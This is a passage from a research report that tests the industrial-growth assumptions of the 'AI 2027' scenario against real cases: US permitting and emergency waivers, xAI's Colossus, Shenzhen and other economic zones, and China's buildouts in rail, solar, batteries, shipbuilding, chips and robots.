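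Transferring ownership would be much harder to justify. The Act's requisition power, now lapsed, was in a separate title from Title I, which suggests that Title I's allocation power does not include taking property. The steel case would also count against a president who claimed the power to take property anyway. The Military Selective Service Act allows the government to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. It covers articles and materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, so applying it to an AI company's datacenters would require an unusually broad reading. The Constitution would require the government to compensate owners under any of these laws.

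The scenario avoids most of these problems because the companies agree to the transfer. They could sell their datacenters to OpenBrain under ordinary contract law, without Title I. Their main legal risk would be antitrust, since six competitors would be combining. A voluntary agreement under Title VII could protect some of that cooperation, but it is unclear whether it would cover a permanent sale.

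If the owners refused, the president could probably issue an order within days, and operators could move computing work between existing datacenters faster than a factory could change products. The delay would depend on the courts. A judge might let the order take effect while the case continued, especially if the government showed an urgent military need. But in 1952, a district judge blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills three weeks after it began, and the mills stayed under government control during the appeal only because higher courts suspended that ruling.

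## Special economic zones and permitting waivers in practice

*AI 2027* allows three months between the announcement of its special economic zones and their first production. Governments can remove rules that fast, but securing land, power and suppliers usually takes years. The Defense Production Act does not waive permits, so a president who wanted such zones would need other laws. The broadest American waiver now in use covers only barriers on the Mexican border.

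### How long American approvals take

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they carry out, fund or approve. A private factory that needs no federal money, land or permit can avoid this review. The lightest level of review takes days or weeks, according to the Clean Air Task Force (2026). The middle level, an environmental assessment, has a legal limit of one year. Projects with significant effects need an environmental impact statement, which has a limit of two years, or three for extraordinarily complex projects. Agencies may extend these deadlines but must report missed ones to Congress, according to guidance from the Council on Environmental Quality.

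Only about 1 percent of federal environmental reviews are full impact statements, according to the White House (2025). Of the statements that agencies finished from 2021 to 2024, 39 percent took two years or less. The median for 2024 was 2.2 years, 28 percent shorter than in 2020, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The council counts from the agency's announcement of the study to the final statement, so its figures leave out earlier preparation and later lawsuits.

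A large plant may also need several other approvals.

| Approval | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Full federal impact statement | Federal agency | Median 2.2 years in 2024 |
| Air permit for a major new source | Usually the state | Up to one year by law, once the application is complete |
| Permit to fill wetlands | Army Corps of Engineers | 45 days for many small projects, and a target of 120 days for larger ones |
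| Grid connection for a new power plant | Grid operator | Median of about five years from request to operation |
| Zoning and building permits | City or county | Weeks on land already zoned for industry, many months if it needs rezoning |

The air and wetland figures are limits and targets, and agencies often miss them. The grid figure comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's data on plants finished in 2023, and it includes construction. No good national figure exists for zoning.

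We can't add these times together, because a company can apply for most permits while it designs the plant, raises money and orders equipment. Suppose design and finance take 12 months, approvals take 26 months from the same starting date, and construction takes 18 months once both are done. The plant opens in month 44. Waiving every approval moves the opening to month 30, which saves 14 months rather than 26. If the plant also needs a transformer that arrives in month 36, the waiver saves only eight months.

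The Center for Progressive Reform, which generally favors regulation, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. It says up to 98 percent of federal decisions avoid a full impact statement, but acknowledges that some reviews take more than ten years. The 98 percent figure may understate the burden, since companies can choose worse sites or smaller projects to avoid a full statement. A government trying to build hundreds of large plants at once could not do that as easily.

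AI could write an environmental impact statement in far less than two years, but it could not speed up a survey of birds that nest in spring. People would also still need time to read the statement and object to it, unless the law removed their right to do so.

### The border wall waiver

Congress created the border waiver because construction of a second fence near San Diego had stopped, which the Congressional Research Service's *Border Security* attributes to concerns from the California Coastal Commission. The REAL ID Act of 2005 amended section 102 of a 1996 immigration law to let the Homeland Security secretary waive "all legal requirements" that would slow construction of barriers and roads along the border. The secretary has sole discretion over these waivers, and courts can hear only constitutional challenges to them.

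The waiver power can clear legal obstacles quickly. On April 1, 2008, Secretary Michael Chertoff announced that he would waive more than 30 federal and state laws to finish 670 miles of border barrier by the end of that year, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Rules waived for U.S. fence*. The department fell slightly short, with 654 miles built by 2015, most of them by 2009, according to *Southwest Border* (2023), a report from GAO, Congress's auditor. About half of that was vehicle barrier, typically three feet tall.

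President Trump ordered a much larger wall in January 2017, and his administration used the same waiver.

| Period | Barrier built | What it consisted of |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2015 | 654 miles | About half vehicle barriers, half 18-foot fence |
| January 2017–January 2021 | 458 miles of panels | 371 miles replaced older barriers; 69 miles had all their lights, roads and sensors |
| January 2025–mid-June 2026 | 74 miles | Part of a plan for hundreds of miles more |

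The first Trump administration's total of 458 miles of border barrier overstates its speed, because only 87 miles went up where no barrier had stood before. Money was a problem at first, and *DHS Border Barrier Funding Through FY2021* (Painter and Singer 2024) traces almost $10 billion that the administration redirected from military budgets starting in 2019. Land was also a problem. GAO found that the government put 62 percent of the panels on federal land, partly because buying private land could take years. It built 66 miles in Texas, where most of the border land is privately or state owned.

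Money for the border wall was no longer scarce in the second Trump administration, because Congress provided about $46 billion in 2025. Axios' *The clock is ticking on Trump's border wall* (2026) reports that contractors still built only 30 miles in Trump's first year back in office, including secondary wall and barriers in the river. Fortune (2026) gives a total of 74 miles by mid-June 2026 and quotes the head of the border agency claiming a pace of six miles a week. Agency data showed 2.6 miles of primary wall a week for most of that year.

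The pace then rose to 3.9 miles a week. Gibson (2026), in *Trump's biggest project is running out of time*, counted 619 miles still to build on November 10, which would take until late 2029 at that pace. Much of the remaining route runs through Texas. The waiver can't transfer ownership of a ranch, so the government has to bring a separate eminent domain case for each plot whose owner refuses to sell. The state of Texas owns 31 miles of borderland and sent its own cease-and-desist letter in July over unauthorized construction.

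The dispute over Big Bend, a remote region of parks and ranches in West Texas, is the best recent test of how long a waiver can take to become usable.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 17 | Homeland Security waives environmental and other laws |
| April 16 | A river guide, a church preservation group and an environmental group sue |
| August | Bulldozers clear land in the national park; the government pauses work after protests |
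| September 30 | The pause ends |
| October 2 | A federal district court blocks the waivers |
| November 9 | The Supreme Court lifts the block while the case continues |

The first two dates come from the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026), and the Supreme Court's order from Scripps News' *Supreme Court allows Trump to resume border wall construction in Texas* (2026). The district judge had ruled that such a sweeping waiver needed clearer authority from Congress. *Ketanji Brown Jackson breaks with SCOTUS on Big Bend border wall build* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court thought the government "exceedingly likely to prevail" because the 1996 law bars the lower court from hearing that kind of claim. The block lasted 38 days and, by the government's own account, cost it almost $500,000 a day.

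The court fight was therefore fairly short, and political resistance probably changed the project more than the litigation did. After local opposition, the government dropped plans for hundreds of miles of physical wall in and near the Big Bend parks.

Section 102 is a workable model for the legal side of the zones in *AI 2027*. Congress would first have to pass a similar law for robot factories, but a president could then probably waive federal and state permits within days, and opponents would have few ways to stop the waivers in court. A factory would still be far harder to build than a border wall, because it needs a gas plant and a trained workforce nearby.

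### Emergency reviews

Agencies can also shorten a review without waiving it. In April 2025, after Trump declared a national energy emergency, the Interior Department adopted procedures that cut an environmental assessment to about 14 days and a full impact statement to about 28. It approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah that May after an 11-day review.

Velvet-Wood was an easy case because miners had worked the site before and the new project would disturb only about three more acres. The federal decision took 11 days, but the company still needed approvals from Utah and did not break ground until November, about half a year later.

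The quickest emergency energy orders have kept old equipment running. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open. The order worked at once because the plant, its staff and its grid connection were already in place. This authority would help a government short of electricity in the first months of a mobilization, but it can only be used on existing plants.

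### Data centers on federal land

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an executive order to speed up federal permits for data centers and the power lines and other equipment that supply them. The order makes federal land available and puts projects into an existing program that tracks permits and coordinates agencies. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that much of the order would require changes to regulations, which would be slow and likely to bring lawsuits.

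The Energy Department has offered several of its old nuclear sites to developers. The most detailed timetable is for Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. The department asked for offers in November 2025 and named its partners in July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Brookfield will build a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus, and NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. The companies expect to invest more than $100 billion and finish construction in 2031.

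Paducah already has transmission lines, water and fiber-optic cable. The president strongly supports the project, and private investors are paying for it. If the project still takes five or six years from the first request for offers to completion, permits are probably not the main delay. But the completion date is for the whole campus, and some buildings could open much earlier.

Other sites have made less progress:

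- At Savannah River in South Carolina, the government had only chosen a company to negotiate a lease by July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).
- At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the department stopped accepting the proposals it had asked for and turned to Ohio and Kentucky, as Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026.

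The administration chose federal land partly to get around local opposition, according to a news summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). A developer there can largely avoid county zoning. But leasing federal land is a federal action, so it requires the environmental review that the same data center might escape on private land. States also keep some control. Kentucky's utility regulator, for example, still has to approve the power agreement for Paducah.

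Congress may go further. On November 19, 2026, the Senate passed a broad bipartisan bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure (Geman 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). Senators had introduced it about seven weeks earlier, after a long negotiation. Both clean energy companies and fossil fuel producers wanted the bill, but some environmentalists had doubts about it (Lavelle and Gearino 2026, *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles*). The bill had moved to the House by November 21, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a tracker run by the conservation group More Than Just Parks. The tracker also records objections from tribes that the bill would weaken their right to be consulted.

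### Colossus: four months in an old factory

Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the data center people most often cite as proof that America can still build fast. Elon Musk's xAI announced it in June 2024 and had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there by September. Berg and Ho put the construction time at just over four months and note that 16 months is usually considered very impressive for a similar project. That makes xAI about four times faster than a good competitor, well short of the tenfold speed-up claim that Kokotajlo and colleagues cite.

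xAI saved much of the time by moving into an empty Electrolux appliance factory. It had walls, a roof, a large floor and industrial zoning. The company bought finished chips and installed them.

The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. The company treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without an air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center disputed this, as did residents of the surrounding neighborhoods, where the air was already polluted. The center counted 35 turbines at the site in 2025. In July 2025, about a year after the first turbines started running, the county health department issued a permit for 15 of them.

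xAI acted on its own favorable reading of the rules, without a special zone from any government, and regulators and opponents responded later. A firm that expects enormous profits from being early may well accept the risk of a fine, so some of the speed that *AI 2027* attributes to waivers could come from companies that build first and settle the permits afterwards. This works only if officials let them continue, and only while there are spare turbines to rent and empty factories near a power line.

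### American zones that exist only as proposals

The United States has foreign-trade zones, which reduce customs duties, and opportunity zones, which reduce taxes. Neither waives environmental or building permits. No American government has yet created an industrial zone with the powers that *AI 2027* describes.

In a 2023 speech, Trump called for up to ten "Freedom Cities" on federal land. The Charter Cities Institute (2025) describes them as places to bring back industry, speed up infrastructure and try out new kinds of regulation. Some supporters want them free of environmental and labor laws, but they disagree about the details. Bloomberg Government's *‘Freedom Cities’ Push on Public Land Gains Viability Under Trump* found that much was still unknown about how the cities would work. The American Enterprise Institute's *Freedom Cities* (2025) proposes a version focused mostly on housing,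 with private developers building the cities over five to 25 years.

Proposals for AI are narrower. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* recommends a federal program to speed up data center construction in chosen regions and, in return, make the centers secure against foreign spies. Concentrating on a few places would reduce the number of officials and utilities that have to coordinate. SoftBank's chief executive has suggested industrial parks on federal land, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI and some states have also promoted economic zones for data centers. The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State “Special Economic Zones”* argues that such zones give companies tax breaks but rarely benefit residents.

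These plans would give a president something to copy in a crisis, like the draft controls British officials had ready in 1939. But none lists factories to convert or includes a schedule for supplying them with parts.

### Shenzhen's first decade

Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, was one of four special economic zones that China set up in 1980 under Deng Xiaoping. A state-owned company had started building an industrial district in 1979 at Shekou, in the west of the future zone. The zone's regulations, which China's legislature approved on August 26, 1980, offered foreign investors lower taxes, easier imports and long leases on land. The zone covered about 327 square kilometers, much of it farmland.

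The output figures below are official ones for the whole city, which is larger than the zone, in millions of yuan at current prices.

| Year | Output | Growth | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 270 | – | Legislature approves the zone |
| 1981 | 496 | 84% | Builders level land and lay the first roads |
| 1982 | 826 | 67% | Work starts on a fence between the zone and the rest of China |
| 1983 | 1,312 | 59% | About 20,000 army engineers become civilian builders in the city |
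| 1984 | 2,342 | 79% | Deng visits and endorses the zone |
| 1985 | 3,902 | 67% | A 53-story trade center, then China's tallest building, is complete |
| 1986 | 4,165 | 7% | Growth stalls after Beijing tightens credit |
| 1987 | 5,590 | 34% | City holds China's first public auction of land-use rights |
| 1988 | 8,698 | 56% | Export manufacturing expands, amid high inflation |
| 1989 | 11,566 | 33% | Growth slows during a national austerity program |
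| 1990 | 17,167 | 48% | Stock exchange begins trading |

Shenzhen's output doubled about every 16 months from 1980 to 1985. From 1985 to 1990 it doubled about every 28 months, and even that overstates growth because inflation was high late in the decade. The earlier pace was close to the one-year doubling time in *AI 2027*, but Shenzhen started from the output of a poor county with about 330,000 people and was next door to Hong Kong's economy.

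Shenzhen's early growth also came largely from construction and trade. By the mid-1980s, critics in China and Hong Kong complained that the zone depended on state investment and on reselling imported goods to the rest of China, although its purpose was to make exports. Factories that assembled toys, clothing and electronics for Hong Kong companies became more important later in the decade. The zone's first five years are therefore weaker evidence about manufacturing than the total suggests.

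Some of the infrastructure took longer still. Shenzhen's airport opened in 1991, and the nearby Daya Bay nuclear plant, begun in 1987, started commercial operation in 1994. The city's population reached about 1.7 million by 1990, mostly through migration, and the migrants needed housing. Robots would not need housing, which might remove one of the larger delays, but they would need more electricity.

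China's other three original zones, Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen, had similar legal privileges, but none grew as fast as Shenzhen. Shenzhen's access to Hong Kong's managers, money and port probably explains much of the difference. An American or Chinese government choosing sites for robot factories would therefore do better to put the zone in an existing industrial region than on empty land, even though fewer neighbors would object to building there.

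### Zones in other countries

The United Nations trade agency UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 special economic zones worldwide in 2019. Shenzhen is much more famous than most of them, and treating its record as typical would be a mistake.

Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019) compared 346 zones in 22 countries, estimating each zone's economic activity from its brightness at night in satellite images. They found that fast growth was hard to sustain and that larger zones and those near big markets tended to do better. The effect of tax breaks and other incentives varied with local conditions. Night lights are a crude measure, particularly for automated factories that could run in the dark, but they don't depend on what zone managers report.

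Research on China is more favorable to zones. Wang (2013) compared Chinese municipalities that received zones at different times and found that zones attracted foreign investment and raised productivity. The later zones brought smaller benefits and did more to draw companies away from the locations they would otherwise have chosen. A government that opened dozens of zones at once might therefore move existing factories around the country without adding much to total output. Waivers that apply only inside the zones would encourage such moves.

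India has some of the clearest evidence that a zone can exist in law without operating. Its special economic zone law took effect in 2006. By March 2014, according to the national auditor, officials had formally approved 576 zones and completed the legal steps for 392, but only 152 had begun operating. Some developers had wanted the land more than the factories. Others lost interest when demand fell after the 2008 financial crisis or when the government reduced the tax benefits.

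A later government can also take the privileges away. Honduras approved a largely self-governing zone, but a later government declared its status illegal. Heise online's *Unregulated tech tests* reported that the companies there were left in a legal dispute over the revocation. An investor who needs ten years to recover the cost of a factory has good reason to worry about this. The factory owners in *AI 2027* expect to earn their money back much sooner, so they might accept a waiver that could disappear after the next election.

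## China's state-directed buildouts in rail, solar, batteries and ships

In 2004 China had a single test line for high-speed trains. By the end of 2025 it had 50,400 kilometers of high-speed railway, more than the rest of the world combined. Its solar, battery and shipbuilding industries also became the world's largest, with heavy support from national and local governments. This record is evidence that China can expand production very fast over five to 15 years when it already knows how to make a product or can learn from foreign companies. Evidence of growth within months comes mostly from single factories, idle plants and products that started from a very small base.

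The table shows how long each industry took to grow tenfold. The older figures come from Chinese yearbooks and industry associations and are approximate.

| Quantity | Main policy | Time to grow tenfold | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of high-speed rail network | National plan, 2004 | 3 years (2008–11); the next tenfold rise is still incomplete | 50,400 km, 2025 |
| Solar cells made per year | City subsidies, from 2007 | 3 years (2007–10), then 9 (2010–19) | 833 gigawatts, 2025 |
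| Electric vehicles made per year | Purchase subsidies, from 2009 | 3 years (2014–17), then more than 5 | 16.5 million, 2025 |
| Batteries made per year | Same subsidies | 3 to 4 years, from 2020 | About 1,750 gigawatt-hours, 2025 |
| Merchant ships completed per year | Five-year plan, 2006 | 7 years (2003–10) | About 54 million deadweight tons, 2025 |
| Industrial robots made per year | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 6 years (2015–21) | 773,000, 2025 |

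Of the six industries, only high-speed rail started almost from nothing, and its first line opened about four and a half years after the government approved the plan. The other five already had working factories when the main policies began. None of the six grew tenfold in less than three years, while robot output in *AI 2027* would do so in four or five months, about an eighth of that time.

### High-speed rail

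China's 2004 rail plan called for 12,000 kilometers of high-speed line by 2020. The government raised its targets in 2008 and 2016 but rarely changed a project after approving it, according to *China's High-Speed Rail Development* (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019). Construction companies could count on years of work, so they invested in specialized equipment, such as mobile plants that made bridge beams and moved from one line to the next. Standard designs also saved time and money.

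China got much of its train technology from abroad. In 2004 the railway ministry asked for bids on 200 trains and required foreign manufacturers to work with Chinese partners. The Japanese company Kawasaki delivered three of its first 60 trains complete and six as kits, and the Chinese partner built the other 51. By 2008 that partner was building new versions without Kawasaki's help. According to *High-Speed Rail* (Amos, Bullock and Sondhi, 2010), the ministry usually set up at least two joint ventures for each product, so the ventures had to compete for later orders.

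| Line | Length | Construction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin | 120 km | July 2005 to August 2008 | 37 months |
| Wuhan–Guangzhou | 1,068 km | June 2005 to December 2009 | 54 months |
| Beijing–Shanghai | 1,318 km | April 2008 to June 2011 | 38 months |

The Beijing–Shanghai line is 11 times as long as the Beijing–Tianjin line but took about the same time to build, because as many as 120,000 people worked on it. Extra workers and money let China build much more track in three years, but did not get a line finished much sooner. Preparation took far longer than construction. The railway ministry proposed the Beijing–Shanghai line in December 1990, more than 17 years before work began, and officials spent part of that time debating whether to use magnetic levitation.

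After the 2008 financial crisis, the government put a large part of its stimulus into railways. Rail investment rose from $26 billion in 2007 to $49 billion in 2008 and $88 billion in 2009. The railway ministry could spend the money quickly because it already had a national plan and lines under construction. Completed track increased more slowly. In 2010 the ministry expected to have 13,000 kilometers of high-speed line by 2012, but the network had only about 9,400 kilometers at the end of 2012 and did not pass 13,000 until 2014.

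The next table combines yearbook figures with those from Lawrence and colleagues for 2017 and Xinhua's *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026) for 2020 and 2025.

| Period | Network at the end | Average opened per year |
|---|---|---|
| To 2008 | 672 km | – |
| 2009–11 | 6,601 km | 2,000 km |
| 2012–14 | 16,456 km | 3,300 km |
| 2015–17 | 25,162 km | 2,900 km |
| 2018–20 | 37,900 km | 4,200 km |
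| 2021–25 | 50,400 km | 2,500 km |

China's high-speed rail network grew tenfold by 2011 mainly because it was so small in 2008. The length of line opened each year only about doubled between 2009–11 and 2018–20, and it has fallen since. The state railway company now aims for 60,000 kilometers by 2030 (Zhu, 2026, *China to Grow High-Speed Rail Network to 60,000 Km by 2030*), which implies opening about 2,000 kilometers a year. China built the network by building quickly for almost two decades, whereas an industrial explosion would need the rate of construction itself to keep multiplying.

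China's rail lines cost $17–21 million per kilometer, about two-thirds of the cost in other countries. But many of the slower lines barely cover their running costs and cannot help repay their loans. The state railway company owes about 6.2 trillion yuan, according to Chinascope, which is about six times the 2025 transport revenue reported in Xinhua's *China Railway's transport revenue tops 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2026). Still, Lawrence and colleagues estimated that the 2015 network earned an economic return of 8 percent a year, counting passengers' time savings and other public benefits.

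The program also had serious management and safety problems. The government removed the railway minister for corruption in February 2011. Five months later, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou after a signal failure, killing 40 people.

### How local governments built the solar industry

Chinese solar firms increased output by 76 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, according to *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, output doubles every 15 months and grows tenfold in about four years. IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* attributes the start of the industry almost entirely to local governments, which supported factories that exported panels. The central government became more involved after the financial crisis, when European countries cut solar subsidies and Chinese manufacturers needed customers at home.

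The process usually works like this:

1. The central government names an industry as a priority or sets a target.
2. Local officials compete to attract firms, partly because economic growth in their area helps their careers.
3. Cities offer cheap land, tax breaks, loans or direct investment. In 2018, for example, Hefei offered a 12 percent subsidy for new solar production lines.
4. Many firms enter the industry, compete on price and learn from one another.
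5. Suppliers of parts and machinery set up nearby, so the next factory can get equipment and repairs sooner.
6. Prices fall, weak firms close and the survivors expand.

Railways used a different version of this system. Provinces joined the companies that built the lines and often contributed land as their share. Because governments were partners, they had good reason to approve the projects quickly. A high-speed line usually goes from the start of its feasibility study to construction in less than a year, while a full American environmental impact statement alone typically takes more than two. But the Chinese figure leaves out the time spent preparing the national plan, and projects still need environmental approval. In May 2011 the environment ministry ordered a halt to two high-speed lines that had failed their environmental tests.

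Banares-Sanchez and colleagues tested whether the city subsidies worked. By 2020, 43 of China's 358 cities had adopted at least one. They compared these cities with others that had followed similar trends but never subsidized solar. Subsidies raised solar patents by 64 percent on average, and output, exports and the number of firms also rose sharply.

Some of these gains could have come at the expense of other cities, so Banares-Sanchez and colleagues used an economic model to estimate the national effect. In the model, the subsidies account for 38 percent of the growth in solar revenue and half of the fall in prices. It is plausible that most of the revenue growth would have happened without them, since the industry was already growing rapidly when the first city subsidy began in 2007.

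*Exploiting the Implementation Gap*, based on more than 100 interviews with executives at 43 Chinese wind and solar firms, finds that local support for manufacturing also helped companies learn how to turn new designs into mass-produced goods. AI might shorten this learning by testing production methods in simulation and sending the good ones to every factory. But competing firms might not share their methods unless the government required it.

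Solar manufacturers have also changed products quickly, raising the market share of TOPCon, a more efficient type of cell, from 8 to 70 percent in three years, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. The switch took years even though the two products were similar and the industry had strong suppliers and plenty of money.

### Idle factories and spare materials

Local competition leads to fast growth but also to too many factories. Chinese solar companies borrowed heavily to expand in 2009 and 2010, when they exported 90 percent of their output. Hundreds of firms stopped operating after European demand fell and the United States imposed duties in 2012. Suntech and LDK, two of the largest, collapsed in 2013.

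A similar boom followed in 2020, when China announced new climate goals and local governments again offered firms land and money. By 2024 the world could make more than twice as many solar panels as it installed. Panel prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25 percent in 2024. China's five largest solar companies cut their combined workforce by more than 30 percent that year. Manufacturers' cumulative losses are approaching $5 billion, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot 2026* (2026).

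These idle plants are wasteful in peacetime but would be useful in a mobilization. Kaizuka (2026) estimates that the world made 810 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025 and could have made more than 1,400. China made 80 percent of the panels. Running every plant at capacity could raise output by more than 70 percent without new construction, if the plants could get enough materials. Polysilicon, the main raw material for solar cells, would probably not run short. Chinese plants can make about three times as much as the market needs, according to TaiyangNews' *PV Market Faces Lower Demand And Persistent Overcapacity*.

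Chinese industry used 74.4 percent of its capacity in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Using all of it would raise output by about a third, but most of the idle equipment could not make robots. Cement production fell by 6.9 percent that year and crude steel by 4.4 percent, so China could probably begin a large factory-building program without first building more cement plants and steel mills.

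Electricity would not limit the first year of Chinese robot production either. China's electricity output grew by about 480 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. That is more than four times what the robots produced in a year in *AI 2027* would draw.

### One fast factory and a whole industry

Tesla's Shanghai plant is a well-known example of Chinese construction speed. The company signed an agreement with the city in July 2018, began building in January 2019 and delivered its first cars that December. It had land, cheap loans and strong support from the city government. Output took about three more years to pass 700,000 cars a year.

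A single plant can be built quickly because other companies already supply the construction crews, machines and parts. When a whole industry expands at once, its suppliers have to grow too. Individual factories in China took around a year to build, but the country's annual output of electric vehicles and plug-in hybrids took eight years to rise about ninetyfold. Chinese companies made about 80,000 in 2014, 800,000 in 2017 and 7 million in 2022.

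Batteries are the best Chinese evidence that an already large industry can grow very rapidly. Output was about 83 gigawatt-hours in 2020, 1,100 in 2024 and 1,750 in 2025, according to industry figures. The later figures include batteries for power storage, which exaggerates the growth somewhat. By these figures, output doubled about every 14 months for five years, almost as fast as the economy of the special economic zones in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

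The battery industry, however, didn't have to duplicate the rest of the economy, because it could draw workers, electricity and equipment from other industries. It still ran short of materials. The Chinese price of lithium carbonate rose about tenfold between the end of 2020 and late 2022 because lithium producers could not keep up with demand.

China's supplier network gives it a large advantage in batteries. China has about 80 percent of the world's production capacity across the lithium-ion supply chain and 97 percent for anode materials, according to International Energy Agency figures in pv magazine Australia's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026). A robot maker in China could therefore get batteries more easily than one in the United States, but Chinese companies took well over a decade to build that network.

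### Merchant ships and warships

China made shipbuilding a strategic industry in its five-year plan for 2006–10. The government wanted yards to complete ships totaling 15 million deadweight tons (the weight of cargo, fuel and supplies a ship can carry) a year by 2010. Chinese yards passed that target in 2007 and completed about 66 million tons in 2010, ten times as much as in 2003.

Part of this growth came from a worldwide shipping boom that ended in 2008. Chinese yards kept building ships already on order, and their output peaked at about 77 million tons in 2011, then fell by half in three years. In 2025 China completed about 54 million tons, which was 56 percent of the world total but still 30 percent below the 2011 peak.

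The economists Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Zahur found that government support for shipbuilding greatly increased investment and China's market share, but that subsidies for opening new yards were wasteful because they created many small, inefficient producers that later stood idle. The government would have gained more by supporting the most productive yards and spending less during the boom.

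Several Chinese yards build both warships and merchant ships. The Jiangnan yard near Shanghai built the aircraft carrier *Fujian* and also builds large merchant ships. Merchant orders help pay for docks and cranes and keep welders and engineers employed, so the navy can draw on a much larger industry than its own orders would support. A US Navy intelligence slide from 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at about 230 times that of the United States.

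That ratio mostly reflects merchant ships and greatly overstates China's advantage in warships, which need radars, weapons and complicated engines. Jiangnan launched the carrier *Fujian* in June 2022, but it did not enter service until November 2025. The first of China's large Type 055 destroyers entered service two and a half years after launch. In a crisis, Chinese yards could probably build extra hulls much sooner than they could finish extra warships. Converting merchant ships to carry troops, drones or missiles might be faster.

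### Why chips have been harder

China set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, which has raised about 690 billion yuan over three rounds. Chinese factories made 484 billion chips in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024, but this is a count of units, so a cheap washing machine chip adds as much to the total as an AI processor.

Advanced AI chips are still scarce in China. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's.

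China's earlier buildouts depended on technology that foreign companies were willing and able to sell. Train manufacturers shared designs in return for orders, and early solar firms bought production equipment from Europe and the United States. But export controls stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced machines for printing chip patterns. Chinese companies therefore have to develop their own or use older machines in slower and more expensive ways.

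Cheap land and credit do little for a company that can't get the equipment it needs. In 2017 a district government in Wuhan backed a new chip company, HSMC, that planned to invest 128 billion yuan. Local officials took over the company in 2020, before it had made any chips for sale.

The chip shortage could also slow a Chinese robot program, because superhuman planners and robot control systems would need computing power. China would have less of it than the United States, despite having more factories. AI might help Chinese engineers design better chipmaking machines, but the engineers would still have to build and test them.

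### Industrial and humanoid robots

China made 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, or about 64,000 a month, up 28 percent from the year before. Output would have to grow more than 15-fold to reach the million robots a month in *AI 2027*. Industrial robots are a better comparison than service robots because the scenario's total includes specialized factory equipment. If service robots count, China already makes more than a million robots a month. It made 18.6 million service robots in 2025, but that category includes robot vacuum cleaners.

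Chinese factories also have experience using robots. They operate about 2 million industrial robots, 4.5 times as many as factories in second-ranked Japan, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

China could convert far more vehicle plants than the United States. It made 34.8 million motor vehicles in 2025, or 2.9 million a month. If converted plants made one robot for each car they used to make, as in *AI 2027*, a tenth of China's vehicle industry would make about 290,000 robots a month, more than three times as many as a tenth of the American industry. China could reach a million robots a month by converting about a third of its vehicle plants, if they could get the parts.

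Humanoid output is growing much faster than industrial robot output, but estimates of it differ widely.

- For 2025, MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, gives Chinese output as 12,800. The industry ministry puts it at about 20,000, according to Adamas Intelligence's *China humanoid robot output to top 100,000 units in 2026*.
- For the first half of 2026, the ministry reports more than 40,000 humanoids made in China. But TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives only 19,100 shipped worldwide, up from 5,100 a year earlier.

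Manufacturers may have made many robots they had not yet shipped, or the two counts may define humanoids differently. Shipments doubled about every six months. The ministry expects output to exceed 100,000 in 2026, about five times the 2025 figure. If output kept growing fivefold each year, China would make a million humanoids a month in 2029. TechNode reports a far lower forecast of 500,000 shipments in all of 2030.

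Production is also spread over many designs. More than 140 Chinese companies released over 330 humanoid models in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *China's humanoid robot boom* (2026). Even with the ministry's higher output figure, that averages about 60 robots per model. This variety helps companies learn which designs work, but it prevents the long production runs that made Soviet tanks and American Liberty ships quicker to build. To get such runs, the government would have to stop many companies from making their own models.

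UBTECH planned to deliver about 500 industrial humanoids in 2025 and to have capacity for 10,000 a year by 2026, according to LINE Today. The carmaker XPeng has begun trial production and wants to make more than 1,000 humanoids a month by the end of 2026. If the companies meet these targets, that would suggest that capacity for a new robot can grow 20-fold in about a year from a very low starting point.

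Demand may currently limit humanoid robot production more than factory space does. MERICS reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, and the International Federation of Robotics said in May 2026 that their use in real production was limited to demonstrations and pilot projects. AGI could change this quickly by giving the same machines much better control software. Companies would then have a strong reason to order millions of humanoids, and production might grow faster than China's rates so far suggest, because those rates were for robots that few factories could use well.

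## China's mobilization law and the agencies that would carry it out

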